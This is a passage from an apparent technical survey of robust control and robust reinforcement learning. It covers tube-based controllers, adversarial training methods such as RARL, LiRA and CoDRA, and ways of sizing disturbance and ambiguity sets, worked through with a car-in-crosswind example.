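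Suppose new data narrow the range of the car's steering factor from 0.425–0.52 to 0.49–0.52. Moving the model's value from 0.4725 to 0.505 would reduce the largest model error from 0.0475 to 0.015. If the control problem has no solution with the new model, the controller keeps the model at 0.4725 and uses the range 0.4725–0.52. The true factor can still be up to 0.0475 above the model's value, but it can no longer be below it.

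Dey and Bhasin state a theorem that, with this backup, a problem feasible at one step stays feasible at all later steps. They assume that every candidate model has a suitable region in which plans can end, even under the initial disturbance set, which is the largest. But they do not need a single steering law that stabilises every candidate, which most earlier methods require.

One step of the printed proof appears incomplete. It combines the old scale factors with a new, smaller cross-section, and the resulting tube can be too narrow to contain the disturbance from a single time step. For example, if a planned half-width of 0.17 shrinks to 0.085 while gusts still reach 0.1, the tube cannot contain them. Keeping the old cross-section while the backup is active would avoid this problem.

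The paper's simulation of a two-state system started from a single initial state. In the plots, the method produced narrower tubes and a lower total cost than a homothetic tube with a fixed disturbance set. The tubes were narrower even before any learning. The paper doesn't quantify either gain.

A Gaussian process box can grow at some states and shrink at others in the same update, so neither argument applies to it directly. The new safe set may then exclude the vehicle's current state. While Herbert and colleagues recompute the safe set, they keep the vehicle inside a smaller level set of the old value function where the old disturbance bounds still hold. This restricts the vehicle more than necessary, but it doesn't require solving the game again.

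## How does robust reinforcement learning use the set?

Tube controllers and reachability analysis work from an explicit model of the system. Reinforcement learning instead improves a policy using a reward r that scores each step. The value of a state is the total reward the policy collects from that state onward, with the reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Robust reinforcement learning maximises the lowest value that disturbances in W can cause, rather than the expected value that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises.

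### The robust Bellman equation

The robust value satisfies

V(x) = max_u min_{w ∈ W(x)} [r + γV(f(x, u, w))]

The policy chooses u, and then the disturbance in the set that does the most harm for that u is applied. The value of the next state accounts for the rewards over the rest of the run. This is the same kind of game as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, except that the score is the sum of rewards instead of the closest approach to a limit.

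In the earlier steering game, x⁺ = x + u + w and the car can steer by at most 0.3 per step. Let the reward be 1 for each step that ends inside the lane, let the run end when the car leaves it, and take γ = 0.9. On a long bridge, a car at x = 1 can steer back to 0.7, but a gust of 0.4 then carries it to 1.1, so V(1) = 0. From 0.9, the same steering and the worst gust take it to 1, which is still in the lane, so V(0.9) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. From 0.8 they take it to 0.9, so V(0.8) = 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. A car in the middle of the lane is guaranteed seven steps, for a total discounted reward of 5.22. On the sheltered road no gust can force the car out, so the value is 10 everywhere in the lane.

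An engineer can solve the equation by starting with V = 0, evaluating the right-hand side at every state, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, because taking a maximum or a minimum cannot increase the largest difference between two value functions. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the largest error to less than 1% of its initial value.

The inner minimum is the hard part to compute. With only a few states and gusts, a computer can try every combination. When V is a neural network, the minimisation has the same difficulties as the worst-case search in a generative set. Adversarial training replaces the minimisation with a second policy that learns to output harmful disturbances.

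### Disturbance sets and ambiguity sets

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a system as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability p(x⁺ | x, u) of each next state. A robust Markov decision process replaces p with an ambiguity set P(x, u), the set of transition probabilities considered possible:

V(x) = max_u min_{p ∈ P(x, u)} E_p[r + γV(x⁺)]

A disturbance set is a special case in which P contains every distribution that results from drawing w from W(x), whatever the probabilities. An average cannot be lower than the lowest value being averaged, so the worst choice of probabilities puts all the probability on the worst w, and the two equations agree.

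A smaller ambiguity set can also account for how often disturbances occur, which W alone cannot. If the hardest gust ends the run with a value of 0 and every other gust leaves a value of 10, the robust value is 0 whenever W contains the hardest gust. If the data show that this gust arrives at most 5% of the time, an ambiguity set with that limit gives a robust value of 9.5. The next section covers how to size such sets, including with Bayesian methods. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) describe methods based on sets of transition probabilities as theoretically sound but say that they do not scale well to complex environments.

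### Training against an adversary

The method of Pinto and colleagues, known as RARL, made adversarial training practical for simulated robots with many joints. At each time step, the policy and the adversary both observe the state and act. The policy receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. Training alternates between them:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, run the simulation and improve the policy.
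2. Hold the policy fixed, run the simulation and improve the adversary.
3. Repeat until training converges.

The adversary has to keep learning because a policy trained against a fixed opponent could overfit to that opponent's actions.

Here W is the range of forces that the adversary may apply to the robot. The designer chooses where the adversary may push, such as on the feet of a walking robot, and how hard. Pinto and colleagues use the force limit in place of the percentile in conditional value at risk, since a stronger adversary makes training concentrate on worse outcomes. They give no formula for converting between the two.

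The researchers trained 50 policies per task with an adversary, using different random seeds, and compared them with policies trained without one. On the four harder tasks, adversarial training raised the average reward in tests without any disturbance. The best individual policy's reward rose from 5,093 to 5,444 for a two-legged "cheetah" and from 5,418 to 5,854 for a walker, but fell slightly for a hopper and a swimmer. The adversarially trained policies also kept more of their reward when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction. This supports the idea that practice against pushes helps with other kinds of model error. The researchers did not use real data to set the force limits, so the results do not show that the pushes resemble real ones.

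### Why a strong adversary stops the learning

A policy improves by comparing the rewards of different actions. If gusts could reach 1.5, a car in the middle of the lane would end up outside it no matter how it steered. Every action would have the same value, so the policy would have nothing to learn from. A somewhat weaker adversary still fills the training data with runs that end quickly, which leaves little experience of normal driving. Pinto and colleagues report that very large forces bias the sampling and make learning unstable.

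Lee and Lee (2026) note in *Taming the Adversary* that the adversary can also converge faster than the policy, and that without a restraint it can raise the cost just by applying more force. It then tends towards the largest force allowed, so whether training succeeds depends only on the hand-set limit.

Alternating updates can also cycle. If the adversary always pushes right, the policy learns to keep left, and the adversary then does better by pushing left. The policy may keep switching sides without learning to handle pushes in both directions.

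### Keeping perturbations within physical ranges

Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, calculate each perturbation directly instead of training an adversary. Their method, ARPL, dates from 2017 and uses

δ = ε ∇_x η(π(x))

where π(x) is the policy's mean action, η is its squared size and ε sets the strength. The perturbation moves the state in the direction that makes the policy act more forcefully, which can lead to instability. The same calculation can change a physical parameter such as mass or friction.

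To keep perturbations physically plausible, ARPL returns each perturbed state to the range of possible states and keeps each parameter between 0.5 and 1.5 times its normal value. Perturbations start out rare and become more frequent during training, up to 10% of time steps for states and 50% for parameters. The researchers chose all these limits by hand. A sequence of plausible values can still be implausible, because ARPL can change a robot's mass in the middle of a run.

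In simulation, Mandlekar and colleagues trained 15 agents of each type and reported only the best, because performance varied greatly. Their results therefore don't show how often training fails. On an inverted pendulum, the agent trained on adversarial changes to the state withstood random changes at every frequency tested, while the agent trained on random changes got worse as they became more frequent. When the test changes were adversarial and more frequent than in training, the agent trained on random changes did better. For changes in mass and friction, both agents were much more robust than one trained normally, and the researchers found it unclear whether choosing the changes adversarially added much.

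### Limiting how much the adversary can surprise the model

Kobayashi (2024), in *LiRA*, lets the adversary's strength depend on a learned model of the robot. The model makes two predictions of the next state and reward, one with knowledge of the disturbance and one without. The adversary is restrained so that, on what actually happened, the two log-likelihoods differ by at most a tolerance ρ:

ln p(x⁺, r | x, u, w) − ln p(x⁺, r | x, u) ≤ ρ

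A weight λ between 0 and 1 adjusts automatically. When the gap exceeds ρ, λ rises and training pulls the adversary back towards mild random noise. When the gap is small, λ falls and the adversary becomes stronger.

Suppose the model's prediction error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the adversary adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ. The average gap is then ½ ln(1 + τ²/σ²), so a limit of ρ = 1.5, the value Kobayashi used in simulation, allows τ up to 4.4σ.

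However, the constraint does not measure whether a disturbance occurs in reality. If the adversary always gives the same strong push at a particular state, the model can learn to predict it, so knowing the disturbance barely improves the prediction. LiRA learns how strongly to disturb the robot, but the designer still chooses the largest disturbance, the mild noise and ρ.

In simulation, a worm-like robot controlled four joints while the adversary moved two, three or four others. The score below combines reward lost through excessive caution with reward lost under stronger disturbances. Scores closer to zero are better.

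| Disturbed joints | Mild noise only | Unrestrained adversary | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1,044 | −994 | −689 |
| 3 | −768 | −759 | −553 |
| 4 | −556 | −394 | −360 |

The scores varied widely between training runs. With four joints, the difference between LiRA and the unrestrained adversary is well within that variation.

Kobayashi also trained a real four-legged robot, using about 80 minutes of experience and simulated sideways forces fed into its controller. After 40 minutes, the robot had experienced little more than mild noise, and it lost its balance under a force of about 150 N, roughly its own weight. After 80 minutes, it stepped in the direction of the force and stayed upright, although the total reward rose only from 682 to 703. It also kept its balance when a person pulled it in four directions. With training extended to 120 minutes, the adversary became more aggressive and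 the robot failed more often, because λ rose too slowly to restrain the adversary.

### Making the adversary pay for force

Lee and Lee restrain the adversary through its objective. Their method, CoDRA, divides the accumulated cost J₁ by the accumulated squared disturbance J₂. The adversary follows the gradient of the logarithm of this ratio:

∇J₁/J₁ − ∇J₂/J₂

Doubling every force quadruples J₂, so it benefits the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples.

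Maximizing the ratio as written can reward an adversary for doing almost nothing. If the cost is c₀ without any disturbance and grows by k for each unit of J₂, the ratio is k + c₀/J₂, which is largest when J₂ is close to zero. Lee and Lee's training rule adds 1 to each denominator, so in this example more force benefits the adversary whenever k > c₀ + 1. The method has no explicit trade-off weight, but the added 1 makes its behaviour depend on the units of cost and force.

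The main test used a simulated double pendulum on a cart, with 20 training runs per method. During training, the adversary could push with a force of up to 5. During testing, the researchers applied a constant sideways force or changed the masses. The other methods included RARL, training with random forces, and an adversary that sometimes replaced the controller's action.

| Test | Cost with CoDRA | Lowest cost among six alternatives |
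|---|---|---|
| No force | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| Force of 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| Force of 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| Force of 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |
| Heavy upper link, light lower link | 6.17 | 1.65 (replaced actions) |

At a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8% of runs with CoDRA and in 54% to 100% with the five main alternatives. At lower forces, random pushes gave better results than RARL, so part of the benefit comes from persistent pushing, even when the pushes are not adversarial.

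CoDRA did worse than RARL on an easier task, a single pendulum. Its cost was 1.91 without a force and 34.1 under the largest force, compared with 0.59 and 28.5 for RARL. Lee and Lee suggest that restraining the adversary helps most where an unrestrained one would do the most damage to training. They acknowledge that the ratio gives no formal robustness guarantee.

### Drawing bad cases from a learned model

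The method of Foffano and colleagues, AD-RRL, learns which trajectories are plausible. A diffusion model learns to generate whole trajectories from those the policy has produced, and a second network predicts their total reward. At each denoising step i, the method shifts the centre of the model's prediction towards lower reward:

new centre = old centre − c_i Σ_i g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of the predicted reward, Σ_i is the covariance of the noise at that step, and c_i controls the size of the shift. The policy then trains on these unfavourable trajectories.

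The rule for c_i comes from conditional value at risk. The average reward over the worst fraction α of trajectories equals the lowest average that an adversary could produce by changing the trajectories' probabilities, provided that no trajectory becomes more than 1/α times as likely. With α = 0.1, the limit is a factor of ten. The adversary cannot introduce a trajectory that has zero probability under the model. The limit applies to the whole trajectory, so the adversary can concentrate its effect on one moment or spread it out.

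Foffano and colleagues divide the factor 1/α equally among the N denoising steps and set

c_i = √(2 ln(1/α) / (N g_iᵀ Σ_i g_i))

They state that no trajectory then exceeds the limit, but this appears too strong. With one Gaussian step and α = 0.1, the rule moves the centre by 2.15 standard deviations. An outcome at the new centre becomes exactly ten times as likely, but an outcome one standard deviation further out becomes 86 times as likely. The formula is a sensible way to choose the strength of the shift, but it does not strictly limit the adversary.

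The policies were trained in simulators with fixed physics and then tested with changes in mass, friction, gravity or motor strength. In most of these tests, AD-RRL earned more reward than the other methods, including domain randomisation, which trains over a hand-set range of physical parameters. When the physics did not change, AD-RRL earned more than the same kind of diffusion model without the adversary on the walker (4,358 against 3,489) and the cheetah (4,126 against 3,879), but slightly less on the hopper (3,280 against 3,347).

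Performance on some tasks dropped when the changes were extreme. Foffano and colleagues suggest that the model rarely generates the trajectories such changes would cause, because those trajectories are implausible under the training physics. An adversary limited to realistic trajectories can therefore miss extreme changes. The training data also came from the simulator, so the model would need real logs to learn what is plausible for a real robot.

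### Giving the adversary a learned set

The five methods leave different parts of the adversary's limits to the designer.

| Method | What training or data determine | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|
| RARL, Pinto and colleagues | Which allowed force to apply | Where forces act and their maximum |
| ARPL, Mandlekar and colleagues | Direction of each perturbation | Parameter ranges, strength and frequency |
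| LiRA, Kobayashi | Strength, which can vary with the state | Tolerance, maximum and mild noise |
| CoDRA, Lee and Lee | Balance between cost and force | Where forces act and their maximum |
| AD-RRL, Foffano and colleagues | Which trajectories are plausible | The fraction α |

Only AD-RRL learns the plausible region itself. An engineer who already has a learned set W(x) can build it into any adversary that applies forces. The adversary outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and the simulator applies

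w = d̂(x) + a q σ̂(x)

where d̂, σ̂ and q come from the calibrated interval described earlier. On the windy road, this limits the adversary to ±0.095 on the sheltered stretch and ±0.38 on the bridge. With a latent-ball set, the adversary would choose z inside the ball and the decoder would turn it into a disturbance.

The same approach works for other limits. An engineer can fit a distribution of friction and mass to real logs and train on values drawn from it. In a traffic simulator, an adversarial driver could choose only manoeuvres that are likely under a model of recorded driving. As with generative sets, the adversary may exploit errors in the learned model.

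### Letting reinforcement learning tune the set

Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, use reinforcement learning to choose W itself. Their policy is a tube-based predictive controller. Learning adjusts the controller's parameters, which can include its cost function, its linear model and the polytope W = {w : Mw ≤ m}. Every update must satisfy

Mw_i ≤ m for every observed disturbance w_i

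so learning can reshape the polytope but cannot exclude a disturbance that has already occurred.

The convex hull of the data usually has too many faces for the controller. A simpler polytope has to include some empty space, and learning can put that space where it does least harm. For example, if the observed disturbances fill a circle of radius 1, the smallest triangle around it has faces at distance 1 from the centre and corners at distance 2. Turning the triangle does not change its area, so minimising volume does not favour any orientation. But if the only obstacle is on the right, the controller has to allow for a push of 2 towards it when a corner points right, and only 1 when a flat face is on that side.

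The controller only needs to store the corners of the hull, since any polytope that contains them also contains the samples between them. To check whether a new sample ŵ is inside the hull, the controller solves a linear program for non-negative weights z_i with ŵ = Σ z_i w_i and the smallest possible sum. If zero lies in the hull, ŵ is inside exactly when that sum is at most 1. The corners are enough only while the matrices A and B stay fixed. If learning changes the matrices, every residual changes too, and the controller has to recompute the residuals from the full log.

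Learning also requires trying actions that do not look best at the time. Zanon and Gros add a random term to the controller's cost function but keep all its safety limits, so exploration stays inside the same tube. If an update would leave the controller without a feasible plan, the system can reject it or take a smaller step.

When a new disturbance falls outside W, the violated faces move outwards to include it. The larger set tightens the controller's limits, and there may then be no plan that meets them, so the controller allows violations at a high penalty. This lets it always choose an action, but it loses the safety guarantee for a time.

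Under the safety theorem, the probability of ever breaking a limit is at most 1 − η, where η is the probability, given the data, that the learned set covers every possible transition. Zanon and Gros acknowledge that η cannot reach 1 for a bounded set without further assumptions. The theorem also assumes that every new disturbance falls inside the hull of the old ones. This is unlikely to hold for long, because an independent gust falls outside the range of the previous 100 about 2% of the time, by the earlier counting argument.

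Tuning increases this risk because a smaller set usually allows a lower control cost. Learning therefore tends to move the polytope's faces inward to the outermost samples in the directions where shrinking the set lowers the cost most. A new disturbance outside the set would also do the most harm in those directions. An engineer can calibrate the polytope on fresh samples, but must repeat this after each update that changes its shape. The fresh samples should come from the new policy because of policy-induced shift.

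### Proofs and trained adversaries

If V solves the robust Bellman equation exactly, a policy that always takes the maximising action earns at least V(x) under every disturbance sequence in W. Adversarial training gives no such guarantee. Pinto and colleagues explain that they alternate between two approximate learners because the computation needed to find the exact equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of actions.

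A trained adversary shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as what it found. Suppose the car that halves its error at each step starts with no error and a planned offset of 0.5 on the bridge. If the adversary has learned to alternate gusts of 0.4 to the right and left, the error never exceeds 0.4 and the car stays within 0.9 of the middle. But two successive gusts of that size to the same side produce an error of 0.6, which takes the car to 1.1 and over the line.

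An adversary can also have less power than the robust Bellman equation allows. The equation's inner minimum lets the adversary react to the action the robot has just chosen. In LiRA, the adversary sees the state but not that action. Kobayashi withheld the action because an adversary that reacted to it would be too strong for moderate robustness.

Pinto and colleagues tested each finished policy by holding it fixed and training a new adversary against it. This is a harder test than reusing the old adversary, but the new one learns in the same way and may miss the same attacks. An engineer can repeat the test with several random seeds, add simple attacks such as a constant push, and report the worst result. For a system with few state variables, Hamilton-Jacobi analysis can calculate the worst case to within the accuracy of its grid and show how much the trained adversaries missed.

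## How large should the set be?

Enlarging W covers more of the disturbances that occur but leaves the controller fewer safe plans. One way to state this trade-off exactly is to fix the coverage at 1 − α and look for the smallest set that reaches it.

### The smallest set for a given coverage

*Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) defines a minimum-volume set as any solution C of this problem:

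minimise volume(C), subject to P(w ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α

Volume means length for one disturbance component and area for two. If the disturbance has a density p(w), the smallest-volume set with the required coverage generally contains the points where p(w) exceeds some threshold. Suppose a set includes a patch with density 1 and leaves out an equally large patch with density 2. Swapping the patches raises the coverage without changing the volume, so a smaller set could achieve the original coverage.

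*Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (2025) maximises P(C) − λ · volume(C) over sets C, where λ is the penalty per unit of volume. The best set contains every point where the density exceeds λ. The paper links this to one-class classification, which amounts to distinguishing the data from uniformly scattered points.

Bridge gusts are uniform between −0.4 and 0.4, so their density is 1.25 throughout. A price below 1.25 keeps them all and a higher price keeps none, so the density gives no reason to stop at any particular coverage. A flat density can also have several minimum-volume sets, as *Formal Definitions of Conservative Probability Distribution Functions (PDFs)* (2019) points out. For 90% coverage, any part of the range with a total length of 0.72 will do, but the controller doesn't benefit equally from each:

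| Set with 90% coverage | Range of error | Planned offsets allowed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.36 to 0.36 | −0.72 to 0.72 | −0.28 to 0.28 |
| −0.4 to 0.32 | −0.8 to 0.64 | −0.2 to 0.36 |
| All gusts stronger than 0.04 | −0.8 to 0.8 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

The set in the last row leaves out only the calmest air, so the controller loses as much room as it would with 100% coverage.

### The trade-off on the bridge

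When the set is a symmetric interval, the tube is twice as wide, and the room left for planning is 1 minus the tube's half-width.

| Coverage | Set half-width | Tube half-width | Room for planning | Time steps with the error outside the tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.4 | ±0.6 | 14% |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.72 | ±0.28 | 0.003% |
| 100% | 0.4 | 0.8 | ±0.2 | 0% |

Each additional percentage point of coverage reduces the room by 0.008. The last column assumes independent gusts and a long bridge. At 90% coverage, one gust in ten falls outside the set, but the error leaves the tube only about once in 31,000 steps, because leaving it takes several strong gusts in a row to the same side. If the wind instead held one value for the whole crossing, the error would settle outside the tube on 10% of crossings.

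As coverage rises, the room left for the controller's plan shrinks faster when the disturbance has tails. For Gaussian gusts with a standard deviation of 0.15, that room is ±0.51 at 90% coverage, ±0.23 at 99% and ±0.01 at 99.9%, and at 99.99% the controller has no feasible plan.

### Why volume is a poor measure of cost

Suppose each gust has independent sideways and forward components, both Gaussian with standard deviation 0.15. The only constraint is the edge of the lane, so the forward component can't cause a violation.

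| Set with 95% coverage | Area | Sideways reach | Room in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (minimum volume) | 0.42 | 0.37 | ±0.27 |
| Square | 0.45 | 0.34 | ±0.33 |
| Strip with no forward limit | Infinite | 0.29 | ±0.41 |

The strip has infinite area but leaves the most room, partly because it allows more risk in the lane. A gust exceeds the strip's sideways reach 5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the circle, because most gusts that fall outside the circle are harmless here. If a 5% chance per step is acceptable, the circle is more cautious than necessary. If there is also a car close ahead, the strip is useless because it allows for forward gusts of any strength. The square then leaves more room than the circle in both directions, despite its larger area.

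### Sets shaped by the task

Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, choose the set's shape by the cost of the decision it leads to. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a predictor on one part of the data and compute the residuals r on the rest.
2. Give each residual the score max_k (a_k · r + b_k). The residuals with a score of at most R then form a polytope with up to K faces.
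3. On n learning samples, choose the directions a_k and offsets b_k that minimise the average worst-case cost of the robust decision. For every candidate shape, set R by the conformal rule.
4. Freeze the shape and compute R again on m fresh samples.

The fresh samples in the last step restore the usual conformal guarantee, which requires the set's shape to be fixed before calibration. Chen and colleagues prove that reusing the learning samples instead can lower the coverage, by an amount that depends on how sensitive the scores are to individual samples.

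They also bound how much the learned set's worst-case cost exceeds that of the best shape in the family. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for large enough samples, the excess is at most

C · [√(ln(4/δ)/(2m)) + 2√(32(V ln(en/V) + ln(16/δ))/n)]

plus smaller terms and the optimiser's own error. V measures the flexibility of the family of shapes. C is larger when the cost reacts strongly to R and when few scores lie near the threshold. For V = 10, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 samples of each kind, the recalibration term in the brackets is 0.05 and the learning term is 2.8. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest giving more data to learning. They treat the bound only as a guide for splitting the data, because its constants are unknown.

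In their tests on synthetic and real data, coverage was close to the 90% target, and the worst-case cost was the lowest or competitive among the methods with valid coverage. When they trained the same kind of polytope to minimise volume, it was often smaller, but its worst-case cost was not consistently lower. When they skipped recalibration, coverage could drop below the target.

Learning the shape exactly is slow because finding R requires a binary variable for each sample. Within 30 minutes, the solver proved its answer optimal in 50 of 80 runs on an energy-efficiency task and in 3 of 20 on a task with a linear objective. The other runs used an approximate gradient method.

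The tests involved single decisions, and for a controller the cost in step 3 would have to account for the whole tube. As with the polytopes that Zanon and Gros tune with reinforcement learning, the disturbances that a task-shaped set leaves out tend to be the most harmful ones. If the obstacle moves to the other side of the road, the set keeps its coverage but may no longer keep the cost low.

### Sets built from a predictor's loss

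A simpler approach reuses the loss function that trained the predictor. *From Data to Uncertainty Sets* (Bertsimas and Boucher, 2025) includes in the set every outcome whose loss relative to the prediction is at most ρ. With squared error, the set is a ball around the prediction. If the predictor also outputs a variance for each component, the set is an ellipsoid that widens where the predicted variance is larger.

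For any loss, the engineer can set ρ with the same ranking rule as in split conformal prediction. For squared error, Bertsimas and Boucher also bound the probability of breaking the constraint, rather than the probability of leaving the set. They assume that the components are independent given the predictor's inputs, and that their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

They used this second guarantee in a simulated portfolio problem with five assets. These are the average radii for a 5% chance of violation, with 5,000 training samples:

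| Noise in the data | Ellipsoid that ignores the inputs | Squared error | Squared error with predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 2.44 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.81 | 2.08 |

At a noise level of 0.1, the radius with predicted variance is about a tenth of the classical one. With only 1,000 samples, the radius with predicted variance was 3.32, larger than the classical 2.39, because the model had too little data to learn the variance. The classical ellipsoid ignores the inputs, so most of the reduction probably comes from having a prediction at all. The version of the guarantee used for these figures replaces a sum over the assets with its average, which is a doubtful approximation with only five assets.

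In a simulated shortest-path problem, some learned sets had larger radii than the classical ellipsoid but still led to shorter routes. Their centres followed the predictions, and this mattered more than their size.

### Does the set have to contain the truth?

Suppose the engineer gives the bridge controller a set with two members, W = {−0.4, 0.4}. Its coverage is zero, because a gust almost never equals either value exactly. The tube is still ±0.8, and a plan that is safe against these two gusts is safe against every gust between them, because the error depends linearly on the gusts. Coverage is therefore sufficient for safety but not necessary.

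Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, make a similar argument about the ambiguity sets of robust Markov decision processes. Let v be the robust value of each next state and p* the true probabilities of reaching them. The robust value is a valid lower bound on the policy's expected return if, at every state and for the action that the policy takes there,

min_{p ∈ P} p · v ≤ p* · v

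where p · v is the expected value of the next state. A confidence region, a set that contains p* with high probability, ensures this for every possible v at once. The guarantee needs it only for the v of the policy that the engineer will use.

For example, suppose a car can stay in its lane, which has a value of 10, or leave it on the left or the right, which has a value of 0. We know from the data that it leaves 20% of the time, but we don't know on which side, so every split of that 20% is equally plausible. The average estimate is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Suppose a confidence region contains every distribution whose total absolute difference from this estimate is at most some radius. The radius must be 0.18 for the region to contain 90% of the splits. That region also includes (0.71, 0.19, 0.1), so the robust value is 7.1, although every plausible model gives 8. An ambiguity set that contains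 only the average estimate also gives 8, even though the estimate is almost certainly wrong.

This shortcut depends on the values. If the left side is a hard shoulder with a value of 6, the average estimate gives 8.6, which is too high for half of the splits. The single point (0.8, 0.02, 0.18) gives 8.12, a valid lower bound for 90% of them, while the confidence region gives 7.7.

The right ambiguity set therefore depends on the values, and the values depend on the ambiguity set. Petrik and Russell handle this loop with an algorithm called RSVF:

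1. Combine a prior distribution with the data to get a posterior distribution over the transition probabilities, and draw samples from it.
2. Start with a short list of candidate value functions.
3. For each state and action, build a small ambiguity set whose worst case is low enough for every value function on the list.
4. Solve the robust problem with these sets, which gives a new value function.
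5. Stop if the sets are also safe for the new value function. Otherwise, add it to the list and return to step 3.

For an overall confidence of 1 − δ with S states and A actions, each ambiguity set may fail with probability δ/(SA). In an example about controlling an invasive species, with 20 states, two actions and δ = 0.1, that probability is 0.25%. Petrik and Russell drew 1,000 posterior samples for each state and action, so each bound depended on the lowest two or three samples, but their theory assumes that sampling error is negligible.

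Standard confidence regions that assume no prior are much larger. For the same example, the usual formula gives a radius of 1.99 with ten observations per state and action. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2, so the region excludes almost no distributions.

In a one-step test with 95% confidence, the RSVF bound exceeded the true return in about 5% of data sets, as intended. The bounds from Bayesian and distribution-free confidence regions never exceeded it, so they were more cautious than necessary. On two full decision problems, RSVF gave tighter bounds than both, but its bounds never exceeded the true return either. In *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, an earlier version of the work, Russel and Petrik (2018) report bounds almost twice as tight as those from Bayesian regions on the species problem. They attribute the remaining caution to dividing the error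 among states, to approximations in building the sets, and to letting the adversary choose independently at each state. These comparisons measure how close the guaranteed return is to the best possible return, so they don't show that the policies perform better.

The guarantee assumes a suitable prior, known rewards, a finite number of states, and transition probabilities that don't change after the data are collected. RSVF may never stop, in which case Petrik and Russell fall back on Bayesian confidence regions. For a safety engineer, the main limitation is that the guarantee concerns the expected return. A policy that leaves the lane 20% of the time can still satisfy it, as long as the bound accounts for the loss.

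### Plausible gusts, implausible sequences

Tube controllers allow for every sequence of disturbances from W, including some that never happen. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a strong wind that blows southeast at one time step and northwest at the next.

Suppose that wind on the bridge can reach 0.4 but changes by at most 0.1 per step, unlike the independent gusts used so far. The benefit of adding this rate limit depends on how the car steers:

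| Steering law | Largest error without the rate limit | Largest error with the rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| e⁺ = 0.5e + w | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| e⁺ = −0.5e + w | 0.8 | 0.33 |

A car with the original steering law is most vulnerable to a steady wind, which the rate limit permits, so the limit helps only for a short time. If the car starts in calm air with zero error, the error can reach at most 0.43 after three steps, compared with 0.7 without the limit. The second law overcorrects, so its worst case is a full gust that reverses at every step. The rate limit rules that out, which more than halves the worst-case error.

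A limit on total energy, Σ‖w_t‖² ≤ E, restricts long runs of strong gusts instead. If E allows two full gusts (0.32), the error can reach at most 0.63 with the original law, which leaves ±0.37 for planning. Over a long drive, E must be large enough to cover all the ordinary gusts, which makes it too large to rule out a short burst of strong ones. If E allows ten full gusts, the error can come within 0.001 of 0.8. Limiting the energy over a moving window of a few steps avoids this problem.

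### Adding memory to the robust Bellman equation

With either limit, the disturbances possible now depend on earlier ones. The robust Bellman equation must therefore include that history in the state. For a rate limit L, the value depends on the previous disturbance w⁻:

V(x, w⁻) = max_u min_{w ∈ W, ‖w − w⁻‖ ≤ L} [r + γV(f(x, u, w), w)]

For an energy limit, the state includes the remaining energy, and each disturbance reduces it by ‖w‖².

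Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) study the rate-limited version for physical parameters, such as a pendulum's mass, in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*. They prove that repeatedly applying the equation converges to a single solution if the policy can observe the current parameter. If it can't, they can't guarantee convergence or that an optimal policy exists that depends only on x. One of their algorithms gives the policy the previous state and action instead. For an additive disturbance, the latest residual can serve the same purpose, to the extent that the model and sensors are accurate.

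The extra memory adds computation. On a grid with 50 points per component, tracking one disturbance component makes the problem 50 times larger. Counting strong disturbances is cheaper. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, let the system deviate from its normal behaviour at most D times, so the state needs only the number d of deviations left:

V(x, d) = max_u min{normal outcome with d left, worst outcome in W with d − 1 left}

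*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this model as a stack of copies of the state space. Each deviation moves the system down one level, and at the bottom level the system can only behave normally.

In the earlier steering game, where the car could steer by at most 0.3 per step, it could survive no more than seven gusts of 0.4. If at most three gusts per trip reach 0.4 and the rest stay within 0.1, the car can cross a bridge of any length, provided it arrives within 0.7 of the middle of the lane.

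Mannor and colleagues also give a formula for choosing D when deviations are independent. If each of 20 steps has a 5% chance of a strong gust, the formula gives D = 4 with 95% confidence, while an exact calculation gives 3. If strong gusts come in clusters, both numbers are too low.

The policy must be able to observe each deviation after it happens. Mannor and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in general if the policy can't do this and the adversary fixes the deviating states in advance. Arbitrary links between the uncertainties at different states also make the problem intractable, according to *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018).

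### Training against plausible sequences

Liang and colleagues limit how fast the adversary can change its perturbation during adversarial training. In their main experiments with simulated robots, the limit was about a fifth of the maximum perturbation size per step. Their method, GRAD, keeps a collection of policies and adversaries and trains each new one against a mixture of its earlier opponents, which makes cycling less likely. Under rate-limited attacks on the robots' observations, GRAD earned 45% more reward on average than the best alternative.

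One existing robust policy did worse against a rate-limited adversary than against a less restricted one. Restricting an adversary cannot make the true worst case worse, so the less restricted adversary must have missed attacks that were available to it. A rate limit can therefore make a trained adversary more effective by giving it fewer possible attacks to search.

The limit on how much the perturbation can change between steps can be too loose. In *TCRL* (2026), this limit grows after every step by a fraction α of the size of the last perturbation. If the limit starts at a fifth of the maximum perturbation, α is 0.1 and the adversary always uses full strength, the perturbation can reverse completely after 18 steps.

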